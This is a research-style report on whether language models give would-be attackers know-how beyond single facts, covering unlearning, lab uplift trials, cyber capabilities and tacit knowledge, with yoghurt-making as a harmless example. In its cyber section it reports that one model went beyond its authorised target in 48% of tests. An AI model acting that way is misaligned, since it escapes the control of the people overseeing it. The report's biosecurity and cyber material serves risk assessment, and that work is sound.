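# Hazardous know-how in language models: protocols, troubleshooting and skills beyond the recall of single facts

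## What hazardous know-how is and what it would mean to remove it

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting it, and in the process they absorb much of what their training text contains. Some of that material could help a person do serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. Some of this harmful material is single facts, and the rest is know-how: written procedures, the ability to find out why a procedure failed, general skills that carry over to new cases, and knowledge that practitioners have never written down.

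Researchers call the added danger uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. A developer can try to reduce it by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Unlearning, which is more ambitious, changes the model so that it loses the chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. This is difficult because most research on how models store and recall knowledge deals with single facts, and a person attempting something dangerous needs more than those.

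### Facts and know-how in making yoghurt

Making yoghurt is a good example because it is harmless but, like much laboratory work, depends on living organisms and sometimes fails for no obvious reason.

A triple is a single fact in the form subject, relation, object, such as (France, capital, Paris). *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) describes triples as one common way to formalise what a language model knows. A yoghurt triple would be (yoghurt culture, incubation temperature, 110°F), or about 43°C. Bauer and Bunning (2024) give this temperature, plus or minus 5°F, in *Making and Understanding Yogurt*, a fact sheet from Colorado State University. Triples probably appeal to researchers largely because each usually has one right answer, so a researcher can test a model on thousands of them and mark the replies automatically.

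A protocol is a written procedure made up of ordered steps, with quantities, conditions and branches. In rough outline, the cook in Bauer and Bunning's yoghurt recipe heats a quart of milk to 185°F and holds it there for ten minutes for thin yoghurt or twenty for thick. The cook then cools the milk to 115°F, whisks a cup of it with a quarter of a cup of live yoghurt, the starter, and stirs this back into the pot. The cook keeps the mixture near 110°F for 4 to 12 hours and refrigerates it as soon as it sets. One could extract a number of triples from this recipe, but the order of the steps is information too. Starter added before the milk has cooled will die. Smith (2025) warns in *Yogurt Made Simple*, a University of California guide, that milk powder makes yoghurt firmer when added to cold milk but forms strings when added to hot milk.

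Troubleshooting means working out why a procedure failed and what to change. Suppose the batch is still runny after twelve hours. Both guides list possible causes, including a dead starter and the wrong incubation temperature, and Smith adds detergent left on the dishes. These lists help, but the cook still has to work out which cause applies. Neither guide explains that if the same tub of starter set a batch last week, the temperature is the more likely cause, which the cook could check with a thermometer in the incubator.

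A skill is the ability to do a kind of task in unfamiliar cases, such as with a new milk. The two guides disagree about which milks work. Smith writes that any type will do, but Bauer and Bunning write that the process does not work for soy, rice, almond, oat or coconut milk, which need additional procedures and thickeners. Someone with the skill knows what each step is for. Heat alters the milk proteins, and acid from the bacteria then makes them coagulate. Given oat milk, that person experiments with ways to replace the missing proteins. It would be hard to say which sentences this ability came from.

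Tacit knowledge covers two different things, what practitioners know but have not written down and what they cannot fully put into words. Smith tells the reader to refrigerate the yoghurt once it reaches "a jell-like consistency" and leaves the reader to judge that by eye. An experienced maker can tell by tilting the jar. Bauer and Bunning give a number, an acidity of pH 4.6, so part of this judgement can be written down.

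These kinds overlap. The figure of 110°F, for example, is a triple, a line in the recipe and a clue in the diagnosis. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides knowledge into factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive, the last being knowledge about knowledge. It also cites an older idea from cognitive science, that people acquire procedural knowledge by compiling knowledge they can state into procedures they can perform. If anything similar happens in a language model, a skill might survive the loss of the facts that went into it.

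### How a language model is built

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. After "leave the yoghurt in the fridge to", a good model gives "cool" a high probability and "evaporate" a low one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model uses its weights and the text it is given to compute temporary numbers called activations, which change with every new text. The weights stay fixed after training, so whatever the model knows before it receives any text must be stored in them, although no programmer entered it item by item.

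Most current language models are transformers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the design by following a single token through it. The model first turns the token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron). Each part reads the vector and adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, if *h* stands for the vectors at all positions in the text, one transformer layer computes:

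*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*_new = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because each part of the model only adds to a running total, researchers can ask how much each part contributed to the answer.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at that position and every earlier one. It copies more of the information, called the value, from positions where the query and key match well. In "warm the milk and stir the starter into it", a head might bring information about "milk" to the position of "it". *Sightline* (2026) points out that only attention does this in a standard transformer. Some hybrid models have other layers that also move information.

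The MLP layer transforms each position separately:

MLP(*h*) = *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are grids of weights, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are lists of weights. The first grid expands the vector into a much longer one, the function σ suppresses weak entries, and the second grid shrinks the result to the original size. Beckmann and Queloz show how such a layer could recall a fact. If one entry in the long vector becomes large whenever the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, a single strong weight in *W*₂ can link that entry to "in San Francisco", which the layer then adds to the running total.

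Their example is deliberately idealised. In real models a single entry, or neuron, usually responds to several unrelated things, and a fact involves many neurons, so there is rarely one neuron to delete. The division of labour between attention and MLP layers is not strict either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, associates attention mainly with routing information and MLP layers with transforming it and retrieving facts, but Beckmann and Queloz note that attention heads recall some facts too.

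### Changing a trained model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as cookery questions with good answers. It changes the weights by the same process as the original training. Many methods for removing knowledge are forms of fine-tuning.

Ablation is a diagnostic test in which a researcher switches off part of the network, for instance by setting the output of one attention head to zero, and checks what the model can no longer do. If the model now gets only the yoghurt temperature wrong, that answer depended on the head. This doesn't show that the head stored the fact, since it may only have passed it on from another part of the network.

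Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact in a trained model by altering its weights. For example, an editor might make a model give 90°F as the temperature for making yoghurt. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) distinguish editing from unlearning by its goal, which is to produce a particular new answer, whereas unlearning removes something without necessarily replacing it.

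Unlearning starts from two bodies of data. The forget set is the data whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data on which performance must hold up. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend a strict definition. Take the original training data *D* and a forget set *F* within it. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch on *D* without *F*. Retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, so developers approximate. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) the usual approximation appears as a search for the weights θ that minimise

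L_forget(θ; *F*) + λ L_retain(θ; *D* without *F*)

The first term falls as the model forgets, the second rises as it gets worse at everything else, and λ sets the weight of the second. The method can remove too little or too much. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) call it under-forgetting when the knowledge resurfaces under a reworded question, and over-forgetting when unrelated knowledge disappears.

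Work on misuse tends to use the word "unlearning" more loosely, and the difference matters for know-how. Suppose a developer deletes every page about yoghurt and retrains. The new model has still read about cheese, sourdough and bacteria, and could quite possibly work out why a batch stayed runny. By the strict definition, an unlearned model should keep that ability if the retrained model has it. A developer who fears misuse wants the ability gone, wherever it came from. Yoon and colleagues do not object to this second goal but would call it something else, such as suppression. They include in this category the use of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber knowledge on which a lower score counts as success.

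### What to aim at

Research on triples distinguishes stored content from retrieval machinery. Stored content is the part of the weights that holds one particular item of knowledge. Retrieval machinery is the set of parts, shared by many items, that fetch an item and bring it to the output. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the evidence that attention and MLP layers perform this retrieval together. The distinction suggests that a developer could delete one item and leave the machinery alone, whereas damaging the machinery would also spoil the recall of many harmless facts.

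Studies of triples cannot by themselves settle whether the same division applies to protocols, troubleshooting, skills and tacit knowledge. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) confines all its experiments to triples, on the reasonable ground that much knowledge takes that form. But *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), which presents a triple-based removal method, acknowledges that triples may not easily capture procedural knowledge. A recipe might be a long chain of stored items. But troubleshooting a failed batch of yoghurt might rely almost entirely on the machinery that the model also uses for a failed loaf or a faulty program, in which case there would be no yoghurt item to delete.

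A developer who wants to remove dangerous know-how must decide what to target. Facts are the easiest target because they make a well-defined forget set. But *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a fact an unlearned model no longer recalls directly can often be recovered by reasoning from related knowledge. If the developer deletes the 110°F triple, a model that still knows to cool the milk to 115°F before adding the starter can come very close to the missing number.

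Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, extend the worry from facts to abilities. They argue that knowledge such as a specific fact is typically localised, while capabilities arise from many pieces of knowledge acting together and so are spread through the model's weights. A model might then rebuild a deleted procedure from harmless knowledge it kept. The paper does not measure how often models manage this, but it seems plausible, since rebuilding a procedure from general knowledge is roughly what a skilled person does.

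Trying to remove the skill instead risks removing useful knowledge with it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making should block only the step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry too. In computer security, defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers, and Barez, Fu and colleagues add that a model with no understanding of security flaws may fail to avoid them in its own work. A skill also lacks an obvious forget set. Qiu and colleagues explain that researchers usually assemble sample texts to represent the capability they want to remove. For troubleshooting, these might describe a few thousand failed batches and their diagnoses, but a model could forget those examples and still be able to diagnose new failures.

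Facts are also the easiest part for a user to supply. Someone who finds a recipe online can paste it into the conversation, including facts such as the temperature. A model that has lost only the facts may still be able to explain the recipe, work out why the first attempt failed and suggest a substitute for an ingredient the user cannot buy.

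## Evidence that misuse depends on know-how as well as facts

If would-be attackers lacked only facts, they could find them with a search engine, and a language model would add little. But if know-how is what limits them, novices with the internet, a laboratory and the right materials should still mostly fail. Researchers can test this using harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and can give some of the novices an AI model to see whether it supplies what they lack.

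### Novices in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest experiment of this kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It was a randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, held in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally screen biology requests.

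The work modelled viral reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA into a ring called a plasmid (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus in cells. Participants also practised accurate pipetting as a warm-up and measured RNA in a separate task. They received a goal for each task but no protocol or teacher, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

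Hong and colleagues had chosen completion of all three core tasks as their main measure before the trial began. Four people in the AI group managed it and five in the internet group. Active Site's summary also gives the success rates for the individual tasks:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
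| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture gap was larger (80% against 62.5%) and was significant. However, Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so this single significant result is fairly weak evidence.

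Hong and colleagues also split the four main tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. The trend is consistent, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps follow one another, so a person who gets ahead early is counted again at later steps. Pooling all five tasks after the fact, they estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

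The estimate is so imprecise because hardly anyone finished the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, and with the lower rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Forecasters were too optimistic as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 of them to predict the result, and the median guesses were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Perhaps people who have a skill forget how much there is to learn, although 17 is a small sample.

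The internet group is more informative about what limits an attacker. These 76 people had materials, equipment, eight weeks and most of what biologists have put online, but 71 of them did not complete the core tasks, so looking things up was clearly not enough. However, neither group received a finished, correct protocol, so the result does not show how many people failed because they never had a workable procedure and how many because they could not carry one out.

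Hong and colleagues suspect that part of the difficulty was tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which a demonstration may teach better than text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Yet cell culture was the task the researchers had expected to be hard because of tacit knowledge, and more than half of the internet group managed it. They acknowledge that this result challenges their assumption.

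*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, similar experiment with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. The volunteers, none of whom had worked in a wet lab, had to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 completed the three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with ChatGPT and three with only the internet, and chemical analysis confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. A difference of one person means very little in groups this small, and experts helped anyone who got stuck.

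That pilot's observations are more useful than its numbers. While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. A model can describe a procedure correctly in general and still be wrong about the equipment someone is using.

### Written and computer-based tests

Models appear much stronger on tests that involve no hands-on work. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties in early 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model got 43.8% right and the virologists 22.1%. Strict marking helps explain the virologists' low score.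 Each question offers between four and ten statements, and a person or model must identify every correct one.

Scores have risen since. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model), gives that model 57.4% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, 48.3%. Progress may not be steady, though. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest flagship as highly capable across its biology benchmarks, but reports mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. Developers have also begun to test different kinds of know-how separately. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) list one evaluation each for protocols, troubleshooting, virology troubleshooting and knowledge relevant to biological risk.

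These scores are for a model working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured what novices could do with a model. Its 57 participants were given questions from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They had either the internet alone or the internet and several mid-2025 models.

Zhang and colleagues say that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. The internet group was right about 5% of the time, so its odds were 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%, close to the "over 17%" they report. AI therefore more than tripled accuracy, but novices who had it still got most of the questions wrong.

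Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI.

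AI's advantage disappeared in one long virology design task, for which the researchers gave every participant the published paper describing the underlying method. The internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that handing out the paper meant participants mainly had to read rather than search for information. If they are right, AI helped novices on other tasks partly by helping them find the right document, which is closer to supplying facts and protocols than to supplying skill. However, the comparison is flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some of the models refused to help.

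A written test also measures only part of the know-how that a task needs. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours and a model's help to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection, the model's developer, acknowledges that such a trial does not measure tacit knowledge, laboratory skill, troubleshooting, access to materials or whether the plan would work.

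Knowing the relevant facts does not guarantee a good decision, even in work done on a computer. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory archives, gave AI agents the records available at the time and asked them what to do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it. This is a small benchmark from a single company, but it would be hard to fix this failure by adding facts to a model, or to cause it by deleting them.

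### Why the laboratory results are weaker

The novices' lack of manual skill probably explains only part of the gap. About four in five participants in the Active Site trial learned to pipette accurately without a teacher, and most of them grew cells successfully. Nearly everyone failed at cloning, virus production and RNA measurement, which also require planning and, for cloning, analysis of DNA sequences.

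Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's notebooks and conversations to see where cloning had gone wrong. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 requested materials. According to the original analysis, 56 of them requested the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 eventually succeeded, so the difficulty seemed to be in the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate for hands-on work was therefore higher than 12 out of 56 (21%), and possibly as high as 12 out of 29 (41%). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice at the planning stage, which involves no laboratory work.

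This reanalysis makes tacit knowledge look less important, but it doesn't make isolated facts look more important. The researchers had given every participant the full DNA sequences, but participants still needed the skill to work out which pieces would fit together. The models of mid-2025 could not do this reliably, so they could not provide that skill. Bench work was also an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. They might have failed because of clumsy technique, a missed step or an inability to diagnose what had gone wrong.

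Poor use of the models is another likely cause, and the computer-based study provides the clearest evidence for it. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices with AI help, so these novices would have done better by copying its answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the laboratory, however, deferring to a model that had chosen the wrong DNA would have wasted days, and a novice has little means of telling when to defer.

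Test questions also understate the difficulty, because an expert wrote them. Someone who reports that a batch of yoghurt stayed runny at 95°F, with a starter that worked last week, has already done much of the diagnosis. A beginner writes "my yoghurt is runny" and may not know that the temperature matters. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, mid-2025 models did much worse with low-quality prompts than 2026 models do. Because a better model can make up for a worse question, it is hard to separate the effects of bad questions from those of bad advice.

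In the cell culture task, neither the amount of text that participants exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. This counts against the idea that participants just needed to ask more often, but it does not show whether they asked good questions.

The effect of the trial's length is harder to assess. When the eight weeks ended, the AI group was ahead at nearly every intermediate step, and it had finished cell culture about six days earlier than the internet group. With more time, the AI group might have completed more tasks than the internet group, but the internet group might equally have caught up.

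The age of the models also matters. Participants mostly used models released before July 2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in cloning. In a virology trial that Anthropic ran, participants using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*. Even so, a plan with four critical errors would presumably still fail.

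Better advice should therefore produce more uplift in a new trial, but nobody knows how much. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. That seems low given the later evidence about cloning, but these forecasters had already overestimated AI once. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

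### How long the barrier would last

Even if know-how is what novices lack, a determined person could acquire some of it without AI. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people who treat inexperience as a safeguard lump together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. They also estimate that learning to run a whole protocol in order, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years.

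These are estimates by experienced biologists, not measurements, but the trial results fit them reasonably well. Most novices picked up the manual techniques within eight weeks, but few completed the longer procedures. Researchers disagree about which skills an attacker would need. Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If so, learning them would delay a patient attacker by months rather than years. But if the attacker ran into undocumented failures, the years of experience would matter, and so would a model that could troubleshoot.

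*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI is more likely to give experts speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than entirely new abilities. Experts can also reject bad suggestions and ask precise follow-up questions, which novices in the trial struggled to do. A trial with novices could therefore understate how much AI helps someone who already has most of the skills.

Machines can also take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology and programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In the same project, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol for assembling DNA on a liquid-handling robot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* counts three successful laboratory runs of this kind. For this step, writing code replaced skill at pipetting, but joining pieces of DNA is a small part of making a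 virus, and someone still has to own, load and maintain the robot.

OpenAI has started to look at longer stretches of laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an evaluation that measures how much of a simulated workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. A simulation leaves out spilled samples and contaminated dishes, so success in one would not show that the model could run a real laboratory.

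### Cyber misuse needs no human hands

Models can do much more of the troubleshooting in computer security, because the whole task can happen on a computer. A model with access to one can type a command, read the error message, work out what went wrong and try something else, so the person in charge may only have to state a goal. An attempt often takes seconds, whereas growing a new batch of cells takes days.

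Several explanations for the weak laboratory results therefore apply less here. The user needs no manual skill and does not have to describe a failure, because the model has direct access to the result. Bad advice still matters, but it is usually obvious at once when a command has failed, and the model can correct the mistake before the user notices.

Developers' own tests suggest that models have become very capable at cyber tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber evaluations in the system card, including ExploitBench and a test involving the Firefox browser. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a software flaw. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored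 100% on ExploitBench, so this benchmark can no longer measure improvement. GPT-6 Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

A perfect score on one benchmark does not show that a model could break into a well-defended organisation, where an attacker has to link many steps while people try to stop the intrusion. But models do take steps that nobody asked for. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. Without its production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's behaviour was a failure of control, but it also shows that a model can find and pursue a course of action without human guidance.

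Isolated facts matter even less when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. Descriptions of many known software flaws are public, and an agent that cannot recall one can look it up or examine the software for another. Such an agent is dangerous because it can plan, test and recover from mistakes. It can supply nearly all the know-how for an attack, even to a user who lacks the skill to begin one, whereas in biology some of the know-how still has to come from a person working in the lab.

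## Tacit knowledge, and whether a model trained on text can have it

Biologists often use the term "tacit knowledge" for the know-how that a person has to bring to the laboratory. Some argue that a language model cannot supply this know-how because nobody has written it down for the model to learn from, while others argue that models already supply it. They disagree about the evidence, but they also mean different things by "tacit". The word can refer to knowledge that people cannot put into words, knowledge that they have not written down, or, for some philosophers, a rule that shapes a system's behaviour without being stated anywhere in the system.

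### What people know but do not tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but usually can't explain how. Polanyi also described a rule that cyclists follow to stay upright, which relates the curve they steer to their speed and the angle of their lean. Few cyclists know the rule, and learning it would hardly help a beginner. Knowledge can therefore be tacit for the person who uses it even though a physicist could write it down.

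The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), according to why people do not put it into words. Relational knowledge is what people could tell but have not, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or do not realise that anyone needs it. For example, a yoghurt maker may never have mentioned that the back of the oven runs hot. Somatic knowledge depends on the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living in it. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which requires a sense of what drivers in that city expect.

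In an earlier study of laboratories copying a new kind of laser, Collins found none that had succeeded from written sources alone. Some of the knowledge missing from the documents was relational, since the original builders had not realised that certain details mattered.

Writers on biosecurity use similar categories. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes somatic knowledge, such as muscle memory for using a pipette, from "weak" tacit knowledge, such as undocumented tweaks to a protocol that someone could describe. It also describes "communal" knowledge, which arises where several fields of expertise meet. According to the paper, AI assistants will probably do little to lower the somatic barrier but may lower the other two. Communal knowledge mostly involves combining specialisms, so it is not quite the same as Collins's collective knowledge. A model trained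 on the literature of all the relevant fields might combine them better than any one person.

Laboratory work mixes these kinds of tacit knowledge. Olvera notes in *Tacit Knowledge* that a protocol may call for gentle pipetting, but how gentle depends on the molecule, the liquid and the pipette, so experienced researchers use somatic knowledge to adjust their thumb pressure by feel. Olvera also mentions knowing that a particular incubator runs hot in warm weather, which anyone could write down. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay exaggerates, because basic coordination is enough for most solutions and introductory chemistry courses teach students to spot a bubble that spoils a measurement. The reply fits the Active Site trial, in which most novices taught themselves to pipette.

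### Tacit knowledge as an inner cause

The philosopher Martin Davies gave "tacit knowledge" a more technical meaning in 1990, when asking whether neural networks can know rules. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies his account to language models.

Davies places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program that looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database has explicit knowledge, because the sentence is stored there. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers happen to match the rule. In Budding's example, the answers of a network that tells cats from dogs might fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well, so getting them right does not show which rule it uses, if either. Tacit knowledge requires something inside the system that produces the pattern of answers, even if nobody can read it directly.

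Suppose a model correctly answers three questions: what temperature yoghurt needs, whether 95°F is too cool, and which oven setting to use to incubate it. Davies sets three conditions for saying the model tacitly knows the temperature.

The condition of semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to mean something. Budding thinks language models meet it easily, because they take in and produce words.

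The main condition, causal systematicity, is that answers with a common pattern must have a common cause. Davies asks for "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor". A model that had memorised the three yoghurt answers separately would not meet this condition. Researchers can test for it by altering whatever produces one answer and checking whether the other two also change, as they would if all three shared a mechanism.

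The syntactic structure condition links the other two. It requires that inputs about the same thing share a property that the network can detect and that sends them all to the same mechanism.

Davies believed that neural networks fail this last condition. A network's activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ from those in "a cup of coffee", so there is no single property for a mechanism to respond to. Budding replies that the property need not be identical each time. A language model represents inputs with similar meanings as nearby vectors, and she argues that nearness is enough for them to undergo the same processing.

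This reply needs some correction. Budding credits the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors at the start. But in a standard transformer, that layer gives a token the same vector in every sentence, apart from any information about its position. Two prompts that contain the same word therefore share an identical property at the input, which makes Davies's original condition easier to meet than Budding allows. The condition is harder to meet when the wording differs, as with "yoghurt" and "the cultured milk in my fridge", because the later layers have to represent the two phrases similarly. Similar vectors are not sufficient either, since prompts about Paris and Berlin also have them and the model must give different answers.

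The argument therefore depends on interventions. Budding relies on a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, to change facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The changes usually carried over to reworded prompts and usually left unrelated answers unchanged, which is roughly what one would expect from a shared mechanism. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or affected other facts. Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well, so an edit can apparently change an answer without targeting the place where the model stored the fact.

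Even if Budding is right, her conclusion is not about laboratory know-how. Countless books state where the Eiffel Tower is, yet a network's knowledge of its location can be tacit in Davies's sense if the network learned it in the right way. A model could meet all three conditions for thousands of such facts and still have none of the know-how that virologists don't share.

Grammar is a better guide to whether text can pass on knowledge that people cannot put into words. Most speakers follow grammatical rules that they could not state, and Budding describes the evidence that language models learn such rules as fairly robust. The models presumably learn them mainly from sentences that obey the rules, not from grammar books. A model can therefore learn something from text that the writers never stated. It might learn how to diagnose problems in the same way, from thousands of forum threads about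 runny yoghurt. Perhaps nobody in those threads writes that you should start with the explanation that is easiest to check, but if experienced people keep doing it, a model could pick up the habit.

Whether a model meets Davies's main condition also affects how hard it is to remove knowledge from it. A developer can remove many answers at once by disabling a single mechanism that produces them, but has to find every route if the model has a separate one for each answer.

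### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI uses the word "tacit" more practically. It worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to build a test called Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, which has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the tacit knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, so that finding the answer means tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people who do the work. The troubleshooting questions are meant to have answers that only people who have tried the protocol know. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) uses the word similarly, saying that its biology questions cover some tacit knowledge, such as the knowledge needed to troubleshoot experiments.

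OpenAI compares models with two expert scores: 80%, which comes from the experts' most common answer to each question, and 63%, which is the 80th percentile for individual experts with PhDs. In a comparison OpenAI published in 2025, o3 scored highest, and every model scored above 63% but none above 80%.

Newer scores are harder to interpret because the models refuse many of the questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 65% if refusals count as wrong and 83.8% if they count as right. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% and 90% on the same two measures. On 60 questions, that means 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 that the model refused or deliberately answered only in part. To reach 80%, it needed 10 of those 16 to be right. This seems likely, given that it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the questions it refused may have been harder. Testing a version that does not refuse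 would settle the matter. SecureBio included such a version, without biological safeguards, in its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI suspects models have reached the test's ceiling and is considering retiring it. The evaluations OpenAI lists for GPT-Rosalind-6, published in October, include no test of that name. The test has only 60 questions, so a score of about 85% has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, and small differences between recent models could be due to chance.

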